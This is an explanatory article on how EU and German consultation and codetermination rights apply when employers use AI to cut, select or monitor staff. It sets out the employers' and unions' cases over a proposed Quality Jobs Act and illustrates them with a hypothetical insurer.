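# Consultation and codetermination rights when AI systems make workforce decisions

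## How workers get a say when AI is used to cut, choose or monitor staff

Workers in Europe have legal rights to take part, through elected representatives or trade unions, in some of their employers' decisions about jobs and technology. Under the weakest of these rights, employers must give representatives facts about a plan. Under a stronger one, they must discuss the plan with representatives before acting, and under the strongest, best known from Germany, representatives can withhold agreement. Most of these rights are older than the technology they now apply to, and the EU's general directive on the subject dates from 2002. Employers have since begun to use artificial intelligence to do work that staff used to do, to plan how many people they need, and to score the people they keep. Unions and employers disagree about whether the older rights give workers any real oversight of those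 decisions.

### Cutting, choosing and scoring

The legal position depends a good deal on what the AI is used for. Suppose an insurer employs 200 claims handlers at one site and buys a system that settles routine claims without them.

The plan closes 60 posts because the work has gone, not because of anyone's conduct or performance. It therefore falls within the Collective Redundancies Directive (Directive 98/59/EC), the EU law that requires employers to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority before collective redundancies. Article 1, as quoted in a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, defines these as dismissals for reasons "not related to the individual workers concerned" that reach a set number within a set period. Sixty out of 200 is well above the required number.

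The insurer then has to pick which 60 handlers leave, and a program ranks all 200 by files closed, errors made and days absent. (The insurer may also have used software to forecast that 60 was the right number.) The reason for the redundancies is still unrelated to any individual handler, so the duty to consult still applies. But the ranking also compares individuals, and a handler near the bottom may have her own claim, for instance that counting absences penalised her for a disability. A German employer must also carry out "social selection", which means weighing length of service, age, dependants and severe disability among comparable staff, and a productivity ranking measures none of these.

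A year later, the system gives each remaining handler a weekly quality score, and the insurer dismisses two people whose scores stay low. This time the reason lies with the individual workers, so the Collective Redundancies Directive does not apply. It would not apply to forty such dismissals either, unless the scores were a pretext. The representatives' best chance to influence these dismissals came when the insurer installed the system.

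Using AI to monitor staff is a form of algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, monitor, score, reward, discipline or dismiss workers, or to recommend such decisions. Both the practice and the litigation over it developed on digital platforms. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*, list terminating or suspending workers' accounts among its functions. They describe three cases that the App Drivers and Couriers Union, which represents platform workers, brought before the District Court of Amsterdam, beginning with a dispute between drivers and Uber over requests for transparency. The union relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, rather than on any right to consultation.

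### How common this is

The best-known recent figure on job cuts comes from Littler (2026), an employment law firm that acts for employers. It surveyed nearly 500 business executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders across Europe in August and September 2026, 51% of whom held C-suite posts. Its press release, *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026), reported that 28% of employers were cutting jobs due to AI, up from 13% the year before. *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), a sponsored LawFuel post about the survey, describes the cuts more loosely as workforce reductions linked to "actual or anticipated AI use".

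Under the second wording, the 28% includes employers that cut posts in expectation of software they had not yet bought. It counts employers rather than jobs, so an employer that dropped five posts counts the same as one that replaced a whole department. It also comes from a sample of senior managers and lawyers, so it is a poor guide to how many workers lost a post. The rise from 13% is still large, and loose wording alone seems unlikely to explain it.

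Sceptical questions from staff may also be most useful when an employer cuts jobs based on a forecast. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reported that, according to the research firm Forrester, 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages. This suggests that some of the plans rested on weak assumptions that somebody could have tested, though it doesn't prove that consultation would have stopped the mistakes.

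The main source on monitoring is a Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion poll for the EU institutions, which the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to. The 42% includes firms whose only AI is a customer service chatbot, so it does not measure how many firms manage staff by software.

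The narrower figure, for performance monitoring, is 36%, but reports differ on what it is a share of. EUbusiness gives it as a share of the "interviewed enterprises", whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as a share of the companies that already use AI tools. The second reading must be nearer the truth, because the same list puts customer service at 47%, and only 42% of the surveyed firms use AI at all. On that reading, roughly 15% of the surveyed firms use AI to monitor performance.

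Surveys of workers give a higher number, partly because they include the staff of large companies. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre questioned more than 70,000 workers across all member states in 2024 and 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, the survey found that algorithmic management affects about a quarter of EU workers and that 37% have their working hours tracked. In *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), the Commission described workers' experiences as largely positive but warned that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress.

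Software that picks people for redundancy is the hardest of the three to count. LawFuel reports that 94% of employers in the Littler survey use AI in HR or employment law functions, which could mean anything from drafting letters to ranking staff.

### Information, consultation and codetermination

The weakest of these rights is the right to information. The employer must give workers' representatives facts about a plan but does not have to discuss it with them. The insurer would meet this duty by sending them a description of the claims system and the number of posts it expects to close.

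Consultation means the employer must discuss the plan with workers' representatives before acting but keeps the final decision. The insurer's managers would have to meet the representatives, hear any counter-proposal and answer it. If the representatives proposed retraining 30 handlers and closing only 30 posts, the managers could reject that and still close all 60.

Under codetermination, the employer may not act without the works council's agreement or a binding ruling in its place. In Germany, a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*) makes that ruling. It has equal numbers from the employer and the works council, plus a neutral chair. The right covers only certain subjects, so a German works council can block technology that monitors staff but not a decision to cut jobs.

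Who holds these rights varies by country. In Germany it is usually the works council, a body with statutory powers that the staff of a workplace or company elect. The French equivalent is the *comité social et économique* (CSE). Sweden has no works councils of this kind, and trade unions hold the rights there. The difference matters because an elected council may lack a union's means of pressure. German works councils, for example, may not call strikes, while unions can. Unions can also bargain for a collective agreement on how an employer uses a system. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) favour this route over consultation alone.

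### What an individual can do alone

A worker who has lost her job can usually challenge the dismissal in court. Unlike consultation and codetermination rights, this right belongs to her individually and applies after the decision has been made. The court looks at whether her dismissal was lawful. If she wins, she may get compensation or her job back, but her employer keeps its scoring system, and colleagues dismissed because of their scores have to bring their own cases.

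LawFuel reports that 36% of employers in the Littler survey whose workforce measures affected existing staff reported formal legal challenges. It also reports that 74% of respondents saw employees using AI more to prepare complaints, grievances or claims.

In data protection law, Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes note that the article seems to be read rather restrictively. A more basic limit is that few decisions seem to be fully automated. Companies told Eurobarometer pollsters that only 2% of decisions are, and 90% of companies said that people take the decisions. An employer that has a manager sign off each dismissal can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated, even if the manager rarely departs from the system's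 score.

An individual worker may also be unable to enforce the collective rights freely. In 2004 a Belgian company, Mono Car Styling, lost a large part of its orders and agreed with its workers' representatives on 30 redundancies, with compensation and support for those leaving. Twenty-one workers then sued individually, according to the summary of the Advocate General's opinion in *Mono Car Styling SA v Dervis Odemis and Others* (2009). The labour court in Liège referred the matter to the Court of Justice. In its judgment of 16 July 2009, *Mono Car Styling SA, in liquidation v Dervis Odemis and Others*, the court held that the right to information and consultation under the Collective Redundancies Directive benefits workers as a group and is "collective in nature". A country may therefore limit the complaints an individual can raise, and may require that the representatives have objected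 first.

The directive's preamble already supported that view. In the text BAILII reproduces, it says member states should make procedures available to "workers' representatives and/or workers", which lets each state choose who can use them. According to Agence Europe, the court later took a similar view of the employer's early notice to the public authority, holding that it exists to inform the authority and not to protect workers individually. So if the insurer's representatives accept a ranking program without asking how it works, a handler who would have asked may have no way to reopen the consultation, though she still has her own dismissal claim.

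### The layers of EU law

More than 15 EU directives touch on informing and consulting workers, by the count of worker-participation.eu. Two of them matter most here. The Collective Redundancies Directive applies when an employer is contemplating enough dismissals. According to the EUR-Lex summary, the discussion must at least cover ways to avoid or reduce the redundancies and to soften their consequences through measures such as redeployment and retraining. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) sets a general framework that applies whether or not anyone loses a job. Member states choose whether to apply it to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, so many of the smaller firms in the Eurobarometer fall outside it.

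Article 4 of Directive 2002/14/EC sorts an employer's plans into three groups, with duties that grow heavier:

- On the recent and probable development of the business and its economic situation, the employer owes information only.
- On the state and likely development of employment, and on any measures it envisages where jobs are under threat, it owes information and consultation.
- On decisions likely to bring "substantial changes in work organisation or in contractual relations", it must consult with a view to reaching an agreement.

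The insurer's claims system plausibly falls in the last group even if no one leaves, because it changes what 200 people do all day. A scoring tool is more arguable, because the directive does not define "substantial" or mention software, and an employer could present the tool as an update to its existing quality checks. The directive also defines an "employee" as anyone protected as one under national employment law, which excludes platform workers whom national law treats as self-employed.

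Newer laws partly cover this area. Aloisi and De Stefano review the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), which covers people working through digital platforms. They conclude that none of the three covers every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. They add that a system can comply fully with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

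### When oversight is meaningful

A right to consultation can exist in law but have no effect in practice. A fair test of whether workers have meaningful oversight of an AI-related decision is whether their representatives hear of it before it is final, can understand it, can change it, and have a remedy if the employer ignores them. Directive 2002/14/EC supports all four to some degree, but some more than others.

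Article 4(3) requires information to reach representatives early enough for them to conduct "an adequate study" and prepare for consultation. With AI, the information probably needs to come before the purchase or design decision, because by the time staff see a system the employer has often paid for it and reorganised work around it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

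To assess the insurer's ranking program, representatives would need to know which data it uses, how much weight it gives each item and how often it ranks people wrongly. The same "adequate study" wording helps them argue for this information. But Article 6 lets member states excuse an employer from disclosing information or consulting if doing so would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business. The article also mentions experts who assist the representatives, but does not give representatives a right to one.

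The directive is weakest in giving workers power to change the decision. Representatives can meet the employer, give an opinion and get a reasoned reply, and on substantial changes in work organisation both sides must aim for agreement. If they fail to agree, the employer decides. This part of the test requires a realistic chance that the plan will change. That chance can exist without a veto, since an employer may change its mind or a union may have the strength to bargain, but an employer can comply fully with Article 4 without giving workers that chance.

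Article 8 requires member states to provide procedures for enforcing these duties and to impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions for breaches. It sets no minimum fine and leaves national law to determine whether a court can halt a plan until consultation is complete.

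## The employers' case that existing rights are enough

Employers' organisations answer complaints about weak consultation by arguing that the problem is enforcement of existing law. A company that consults too late may already have broken the law, they say, and a new law would not make it comply. They made this argument in 2026, when the European Commission consulted them on the Quality Jobs Act, EU legislation planned for late that year that would cover algorithmic management, among other subjects. According to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), 22 employer organisations and 12 trade unions took part in the first round.

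BusinessEurope (2026), which speaks for national business federations, told the Commission that additional legal requirements for AI at work were "not necessary". Lilliehöök made a broader claim in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, written for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise that October: "The main challenge is not a lack of regulation". Before the Commission legislates, she wants it to show "a genuine regulatory gap", meaning one that better guidance or enforcement could not close.

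### Labour law that applies whatever the tool

Most of the older labour law does not mention software, and employers count this as a strength. An insurer that closes 60 posts has to consult on the redundancies whether it gives the work to an AI system, moves it abroad or loses a large customer. SGI Europe, which represents employers in public services such as energy, transport and healthcare, makes a similar point about health and safety law. Its *First-phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU* (2026) describes the EU's safety framework as "deliberately technology neutral". Employers must assess risks to their staff, including the psychological risks of intense work or low autonomy. A scoring system that puts claims handlers under constant pressure would fall within that duty.

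In *AI at work* (2026), the confederation of German employers' associations, BDA, cites the EU's Framework Directive on Safety and Health at Work, which requires employers to consult workers and their representatives on the planning and introduction of new technologies. BDA also reads Directive 2002/14/EC as giving workers a right to information and consultation on AI. BusinessEurope lists ten EU laws that it says already govern AI at work, including equality law and working time law.

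On this view, the law covers the insurer at every stage. The insurer must consult about the claims system while planning it, assess the risks when installing it, and consult again before any collective redundancies. If it later dismisses a claims handler because of her score, she can sue under equality or dismissal law.

General rules also avoid the problem of defining algorithmic management. BDA notes that the term includes programs for planning shifts, allocating tasks and checking quality, which need no AI and which companies have used for decades. A law aimed at dismissals by AI could therefore impose new duties on a hospital that uses rota software. Anyone drafting such a law seems to need an answer to this objection, since a narrower definition would exclude some harmful systems.

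Each stage has a rule, but the employers' case is weak on what those rules require the employer to discuss. The safety directive requires consultation on how new technology affects safety and health, so the insurer could discuss stress and screen time without saying how many posts it expects to cut. Directive 2002/14/EC reaches further, but the insurer can dispute whether it covers a scoring tool, so representatives may still not get to discuss how the program ranks people.

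### Data protection and the AI Act

Employers also argue that EU law already regulates the data and the systems. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, sees "no need for additional AI specific labour legislation" because the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive are enough. BDA points out that the AI Act generally treats AI used in personnel management as high-risk. Employers must tell staff before using such a system and must assign competent people to oversee it. The GDPR limits which personal data employers may process.

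Another law would regulate a tool that other laws already cover. BDA complains that employers face parallel rules on workplace AI for safety, fairness, privacy and other purposes. BusinessEurope proposes a single guide to the existing requirements, which would help small firms in particular.

Some employer representatives support the argument by pointing to the number of existing laws. In a counter-opinion recorded by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2025), Isabel Yglesias cited 116 legislative instruments covering AI and said that no gaps existed. The number is weak evidence, because a hundred laws could apply to a ranking program without any letting a works council see the program's criteria.

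The Commission, however, says that the two main laws cover algorithmic management only partially, Paulic reported for Agence Europe, because the GDPR applies only where a system processes personal data and the AI Act only where it meets the legal definition of AI. The insurer's forecast that it needs 60 fewer handlers might use no personal data, only claim volumes and processing times. A ranking based on fixed weights in a spreadsheet might not count as AI. The Commission also notes that both laws allow rules more favourable to workers, although it agrees with employers that any new EU action should avoid duplication.

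DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a digital industry association, makes the stronger claim that the GDPR "guarantees that humans remain in control of workplace decisions, such as dismissals". This goes too far, because a manager's sign-off may be enough to take a dismissal outside Article 22. Even *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), which is written for employers, calls a promise that a person reviews every decision "operationally untenable". It recommends defining which decisions need review and includes dismissals among its examples.

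SGI Europe concedes that applying the existing safeguards "can be complex", because duties depend on thresholds, how the law classifies a system and national choices, and that this leaves employers and workers uncertain. It concludes that the law needs clarification before anyone adds to it. But if employers struggle to work out which duties apply, elected representatives with less legal help probably struggle more. One clear workplace rule might be simpler for both sides than a guide to ten laws.

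### National bargaining models

Sweden leaves much of its labour regulation to unions and employers, and its employers fear that detailed EU rules would take over subjects the two sides now settle themselves. Lilliehöök therefore asks the Commission to respect national models and the independence of unions and employers.

SGI Europe says that if the EU based new rules on data protection law instead of labour law, unions and employers might have less room to adapt them by collective agreement. It also says that a broad definition of "worker" could blur the line between employees and the self-employed, which could unsettle the bargaining system in countries where collective agreements apply only to employees.

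SGI Europe also has some evidence that bargaining can deal with AI. European employers and unions have an Autonomous Framework Agreement on Digitalisation, and they jointly track how their national members apply it. SGI Europe reports that this tracking found collective agreements and workplace procedures on transparency, human oversight, data use and monitoring. SGI Europe concludes that results depend less on new rules than on the capacity of both sides and the quality of their dialogue.

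That is a good argument for bargaining where both sides want to bargain, but it offers less to staff whose employer refuses. BusinessEurope opposes "any mandatory approach to social dialogue and collective bargaining" and defends each side's freedom "to engage or not". Under that position, an employer could reject a new legal duty and also refuse to negotiate the agreement that was supposed to make the duty unnecessary.

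The EU could probably avoid much of the disturbance by drafting a directive that sets a minimum and lets collective agreements fill in the details. SGI Europe itself asks for clauses giving unions and employers a role in implementing any Quality Jobs Act. The objection is much stronger against uniform, detailed rules than against a minimum right to consultation.

### The complaint about delay in Germany

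German employers instead want an existing right narrowed. They say that codetermination over monitoring technology delays ordinary software as well as surveillance tools.

Brenscheidt wrote his toolkit for the CHRO Association, a membership body for heads of human resources. The association tells members on its summary page, *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), that representatives in Germany "hold a veto, not just a voice", though the conciliation board can overrule that veto. Brenscheidt's account of how delay builds up is plausible. AI suppliers often retrain and update their products, and without an agreed procedure each update can reopen negotiations. Data protection, performance management and training may each need their own talks. If departments negotiate separately, the works council can take the strictest terms any of them accepts and apply them to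 every system.

His remedies mostly keep the right in place. He suggests agreements that cover categories of AI use instead of named products and require renegotiation only for material changes. He also tells employers to brief the works council before proposing a particular system, and says companies that do this report shorter negotiations. Those reports are the toolkit's only evidence on timing, and they include no measured delay. They also suggest that employers cause some of the delay by involving the council late.

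Other employer sources are no more precise. In *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025), the law firm GÖRG says that negotiations over IT systems "typically take months", but gives no data. It adds that the two sides usually argue about data protection, which the Hesse Regional Labour Court ruled in December 2024 lies outside mandatory codetermination. If GÖRG is right that this ruling will speed up talks, some of those months were spent on a subject that the works council had no power to insist on. In an older statement to the German parliament, BDA also complained of months of talks over a single software update. The complaint is evidently long-standing, but its repetition does not show how common such cases are.

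BDA's 2026 paper reports that 37% of German companies use AI. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 85% named data protection as the biggest obstacle, 81% feared further legal restrictions and 76% felt unsettled by unclear rules. The survey is old for a technology that has changed so quickly. Its results also concern data protection and legal uncertainty, so they don't support the claim that works councils slow adoption.

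BDA nevertheless wants substantial changes. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, a news agency report of 2 September 2026, it proposes that:

- employers may decide provisionally in especially urgent cases, without the works council's consent or a conciliation board ruling
- negotiations over major operational changes, such as closures and redundancies, have a deadline, after which the employer can decide alone and the council can review the decision afterwards
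- works councils become smaller, with fewer members released from their normal work
- councils can hold elections electronically and meet online.

BDA's president, Rainer Dulger, justified the proposals by citing lost orders and delayed digitalisation, but put no figure on either. The union IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day. André Arenz, a member of the union's board, said in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall* that companies with codetermination do better work and are demonstrably better prepared for the future. He also gave no figures.

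The German government has taken a more limited position. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) describes a plan of 2 July to speed up the introduction of software and AI without fundamentally questioning codetermination. The government wanted employers and unions to help work out the details first. That looks difficult. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported in December that BDA and the union confederation DGB had agreed on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of codetermination.

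Negotiations may well take months. But buying, testing and securing a large system also takes time, so to show that codetermination causes the delay, employers would need to compare similar software projects in companies with and without works councils. Both kinds of company should be easy to find. The employer-friendly German Economic Institute, cited in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung report, found works councils in only 7% of workplaces, but these are mainly large companies, so the councils represent about a third of private-sector employees.

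### Sufficient rights that employers want to cut

Some employer organisations defend the present level of protection and, in the same document, ask for it to be reduced. BusinessEurope names four directives that guarantee workers' involvement, including the newly revised one on European Works Councils, which represent staff in multinational companies. In an annex, it asks the EU to delete several of that directive's requirements, including the mandatory prior procedure and management's duty to reply in writing. It also counts the Platform Work Directive among the laws that already govern AI at work, but asks for the directive's articles on human oversight and human review to be simplified. Bitkom told the German parliament that existing codetermination rules cover AI sufficiently, but also that codetermination over technical systems should apply only when employers actually use data to monitor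 staff.

Employers can reasonably reply that workers may need no further rights even if the procedure for exercising existing ones is badly designed. Suppose the insurer must negotiate for two months over an update that changes only the colour of a menu. The handlers gain nothing from the delay, and exempting such updates would leave them just as well protected.

The reply works for some of the proposals. Online meetings and Brenscheidt's exemption for minor updates save time without taking any important decision away from the works council. A deadline could do the same if it left enough time to study the system. The reply works less well for provisional decisions and review afterwards. If the insurer could switch on its scoring system before a ruling, handlers might already have warnings on file when the ruling came. With review after a redundancy, the worker would already have been made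 redundant before the review began. Bitkom's proposal would also change what the right covers, because the works council could no longer insist on limits before a system capable of monitoring came into daily use.

An employer who wants those larger changes has to argue that workers have more protection than they need, which is harder than arguing against new EU law.

### The facts the case depends on

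The case against new rights, and the German case for narrower ones, depend on several factual claims:

- Employers treat AI tools as covered by the general consultation duties, and consult before they buy or design them.
- The GDPR and the AI Act give workers' representatives enough information to question a system, in addition to what they give individuals.
- Enough workers have a union or works council that can use these rights.
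- Authorities and courts can make employers comply without new legislation.
- Collective agreements on AI reach workplaces where the employer would prefer not to negotiate.
- EU minimum rules would displace national bargaining instead of supporting it.
- Codetermination, and not late briefing or ordinary technical work, causes most of the delay in German software projects, and the delay costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

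## The unions' and reformers' case for new rights over algorithms

Trade unions and some labour law scholars dispute most of these claims. They argue that better enforcement would not be enough, because the main duty to discuss job cuts begins only when an employer is contemplating dismissals, and by then it has often made the most important decisions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) made this argument to the Commission in a reply of 28 January. Aloisi and De Stefano made a similar one in November, with more emphasis on collective bargaining.

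### Why redundancy talks can come too late

Suppose the insurer signs a five-year contract for its claims system after telling its board that the system will save 60 salaries. It sets the software to settle all small claims and pass the rest to people. It stops replacing handlers who leave and cancels a training course. When it opens talks on redundancies a year later, the representatives can still propose retraining 30 handlers, but the insurer would then be paying for both the software and half the salaries it had planned to save. Its managers could answer every point in good faith and still have little room to change the plan.

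The ETUC therefore wants a legal duty to inform and consult workers on investment and restructuring decisions that affect production and employment. It also wants companies to plan such changes with unions. It wants additional binding rules for the stage before the Collective Redundancies Directive applies, where the EU's main text on anticipating restructuring, a 2013 framework, is not binding. It does not ask the EU to reopen the directive itself. Kirton-Darling (2026) makes the same complaint about heavy industry in *Europe's Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act*, writing that restructuring "still happens to workers, not with them".

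The ETUC's evidence that earlier involvement saves jobs is weaker. It cites a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, as showing far fewer job losses where unions take part. But unions may be stronger in companies that could afford to keep more staff anyway. The ETUC also argues that existing laws have "clearly failed to prevent" the current wave of plant closures. That proves little, because a duty to consult never guaranteed that plants would stay open, and in the same reply the ETUC blames high energy costs and subsidised foreign competitors for much of industry's trouble.

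Early consultation is also difficult because the insurer may know little about the system before buying it beyond what the supplier has said. At that stage, nobody can say with confidence whether 60 posts will go or 20. After a trial both sides would know more, but the insurer would have committed more money. To address this, the ETUC proposes that employers assess a system's effects on workers before introducing it, before any substantial change and regularly afterwards, involving unions and other representatives each time. This takes more time than a single consultation, but it deals with the problem better than trying to choose one right moment.

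### Lawful data and unfair targets

Reformers also think employers expect too much of data protection law. If the insurer raises the daily target from 30 files to 40 and measures output with accurate, lawfully collected data, a handler who cannot keep up has few grounds for complaint under the GDPR. Aloisi and De Stefano add that employers may raise targets because AI supposedly makes staff faster, even when staff spend a lot of time correcting its mistakes.

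Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, summarises Eurofound's survey research on algorithmic management. Workers subject to it report heavier workloads, more time pressure and more stress. Of the three practices Eurofound examined, performance monitoring had the clearest link with poor health. The link doesn't show that monitoring caused the poor health, because employers may be more likely to monitor jobs that were already stressful.

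The article also describes a campaign over Amazon's warehouses. In a 2023 survey, 57% of the Amazon employees who replied said the company's monitoring had harmed their mental health. UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, asked data protection authorities to intervene. Those authorities can deal with the part of the complaint about surveillance, but much of it is about the pace and pressure of work, which are not really within their remit.

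Safety law narrows this gap, but a stress assessment does not have to explain why the insurer chose 40 files instead of 35, or give the handlers any say in the number.

Data protection law does not limit how many jobs an employer may cut. The ETUC says the same of the AI Act, and in January it feared that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would weaken both laws. It therefore argues that enforcing them better would not be enough.

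### Couriers and claims handlers

The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported on 2 December that the deadline for writing these rights into national law had arrived. The directive gives the insurer's handlers none of these rights, even if similar software scores them.

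The ETUC finds this hard to defend, since platform workers usually have weaker protection than employees in other respects. But a handler normally has an employment contract and protection against unfair dismissal, and perhaps a works council, which many couriers lack. The comparison is a good reason to apply similar rules to similar software, though it doesn't show that employees are worse off overall.

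Reformers have better evidence that employees lack information. In a Eurobarometer survey cited by the ETUC, only 18% of workers said their employer had given them a detailed explanation of the digital technologies it used to manage them, and only 6% had seen the results of the automated analysis. Some of the other workers may never have asked, and some employers may use very simple tools. Even so, the figures weaken the employers' claim that existing law makes these systems transparent. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa told Finunions that workers have no real chance to negotiate without information.

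### What the European Parliament asked for

The most detailed official plan for new rights is the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a resolution of 17 December 2025. Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it asked the Commission to do so and set out the contents in an annex. The rules would apply to every employer and worker in the EU and use the Platform Work Directive's definition of algorithmic management, which covers automated monitoring and decision-making whether or not the software counts as AI. That definition could include a ranking in a spreadsheet, but also the rota software that BDA worries about. Parliament addresses that concern by making the burden proportionate to the size of the employer, the technology and the risk.

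On **information**, an employer would have to tell affected workers and their representatives in writing about the systems it uses or plans to use. It would describe:

- what each system is for, how it works and which decisions it makes or supports
- how it affects working conditions and employment status
- what data it processes about workers, and who receives the data
- who oversees it, and what training affected workers will get.

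Employers would have to provide the information by a worker's first day, before any change that substantially affects working conditions, and whenever workers or their representatives ask. The insurer's handlers would learn that the ranking program counts files closed, errors and absences. They might not learn how much weight each item has, because Parliament limits the description to what workers need to do their work, understand how the system influences decisions about them and exercise their rights. The ETUC would also require employers to document a system's decision logic and performance criteria and show representatives the documents.

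The consultation proposal builds on Directive 2002/14/EC. Parliament would treat a new system or an update as a decision likely to bring "substantial changes" if it directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. The insurer could no longer avoid consultation by calling its scoring tool an update to its quality checks. It would have to discuss subjects including workload, safeguards against bias, human review and help from experts, with a view to reaching agreement. If the talks failed, it could still switch the tool on. Because the duty depends on the 2002 directive, small firms it doesn't cover would presumably be exempt, even though Parliament wants the rules as a whole to cover every employer.

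Parliament wants the people who supervise a system to have the training and authority to override it. Workers could demand an explanation of decisions that the system made or substantially supported, and ask for a review if they believed a decision had infringed their rights. If the review confirmed an infringement, the employer would have to remedy it, if appropriate by changing or withdrawing the system, and pay adequate compensation. Representatives could also request a review of the whole system if they had a justified concern about bias, faults or danger to health, so workers would not have to rely on challenging decisions individually.

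A human being would always have to take decisions on dismissal, hiring, contract renewals, pay changes and discipline, and those decisions would be open to human review. This may change less than it seems to, since most companies say that people already take these decisions. The rule helps only if the manager can realistically disagree with the algorithm's score. Parliament recognised this, warning that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise". It also cited an OECD survey in which 27% of managers were concerned that they could not follow the logic of their algorithmic tools, which would make it hard to review a dismissal based on them.

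The annex would give the 200 handlers more influence over who leaves and how the insurer scores those who stay than over whether it cuts the 60 posts. The insurer could argue that a program for settling customers' claims neither monitors handlers nor makes decisions about them, and so is not algorithmic management. It could say the same of the forecast that it needs 60 fewer people. Unions therefore also want legislation on "just transition", their term for managing economic change so that the losses don't fall on workers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that Parliament has separately asked for a directive on this, and the ETUC reports that 420 members voted for the request in January 2026. For workers whose jobs AI replaces, this request may matter more than Parliament's request on algorithmic management.

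### Human review or a ban

The ETUC would go further than Parliament on dismissals. It wants to prohibit the use of algorithmic systems for dismissal, discipline, demotion and deactivation. Read literally, this ban would stop the insurer from using its weekly scores to dismiss two handlers, even if a manager had checked every file.

A ban would remove the risk that a manager signs whatever the system recommends, but its scope would be hard to define. A supervisor's written appraisal may rely on the same scores, and an attendance system may provide the evidence in an ordinary misconduct case. Software records can also help a worker disprove her manager's complaint. The ETUC also demands a right to human review of significant decisions made with the support of AI, so it may intend a narrower ban than its wording suggests.

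The ETUC describes four cases from public administration to show the danger of automation without safeguards. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after relying on automated risk profiles. In Britain, an algorithm marked down many school leavers' grades in 2020, and teachers could not meaningfully intervene. In none of the four cases did an employer's algorithm dismiss a worker, though the ETUC considers the parallels close.

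The French case is the most relevant to consultation. The tax authorities introduced a system to find undeclared swimming pools from satellite images and largely left their own land surveyors out of its design. According to the ETUC, this raised concerns about data quality and the surveyors' professional judgement. The case is a good argument for consulting staff early. The other cases support giving a reviewer real power at least as well as they support a ban.

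### Consultation, bargaining or a veto

Reformers also disagree about what should happen after representatives receive the information. Parliament chose consultation, while Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over both the design and the introduction of systems. A union could then try to get a limit into a collective agreement, such as using scores only for training during the first year, perhaps in return for accepting the system sooner.

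They want minimum rights that do not depend on bargaining, including disclosure of the data and criteria behind important decisions, risk assessments and independent human review. Employers would remain responsible for software they bought and would have to suspend harmful systems. Parliament's annex has no equally general duty to suspend a system, and it does not require employers to keep a system switched off until consultation ends.

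The ETUC's position lies between the two. It wants stronger rights to consultation, participation and bargaining, and outside experts at the employer's expense. It also thinks Parliament should have more explicitly required companies to set up a permanent body where managers and workers discuss AI. Neither its demands on algorithms nor Parliament's include a general right for representatives to block a system, although Parliament would let countries keep or introduce stronger rights. German-style codetermination would therefore survive where it exists but not spread to the rest of the EU.

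A veto is attractive to a works council that is not allowed to strike, because the employer has to negotiate even if the council has no other means of pressure. But a veto requires some way to settle deadlocks, such as Germany's conciliation board, and countries without one would have to create it. Bargaining rights fit more easily into countries such as Sweden, where unions already hold them.

Bargaining offers much less where unions are weak. The ETUC says that there are "still very few agreements" on introducing AI, that employers are reluctant to negotiate, and that union membership is often lowest in Southern and Eastern Europe. SGI Europe found that agreements on AI exist, but it doesn't say how many workers they cover, so its finding doesn't contradict the ETUC. A law that relied on bargaining alone would probably do least for the workers who already have the least protection. A minimum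 duty to consult, with room for unions to negotiate more, seems a better starting point, though consultation may change little if employers face no pressure to act on it.

### The employers' reply on duplication

The ETUC argues that introducing AI systems at work already counts as a substantial change under Directive 2002/14/EC. This argument helps employers who say that a new law would duplicate existing ones. If it is correct, they can answer that the duty to consult already exists and that the Commission should enforce it instead of writing it again.

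But the insurer can dispute this reading, and its works council might have to go to court while the scoring tool is already running. A sentence in a new law would settle the point. Parliament's proposal does roughly that, and it uses the existing consultation procedure instead of adding another, so the charge of duplication is weak here.

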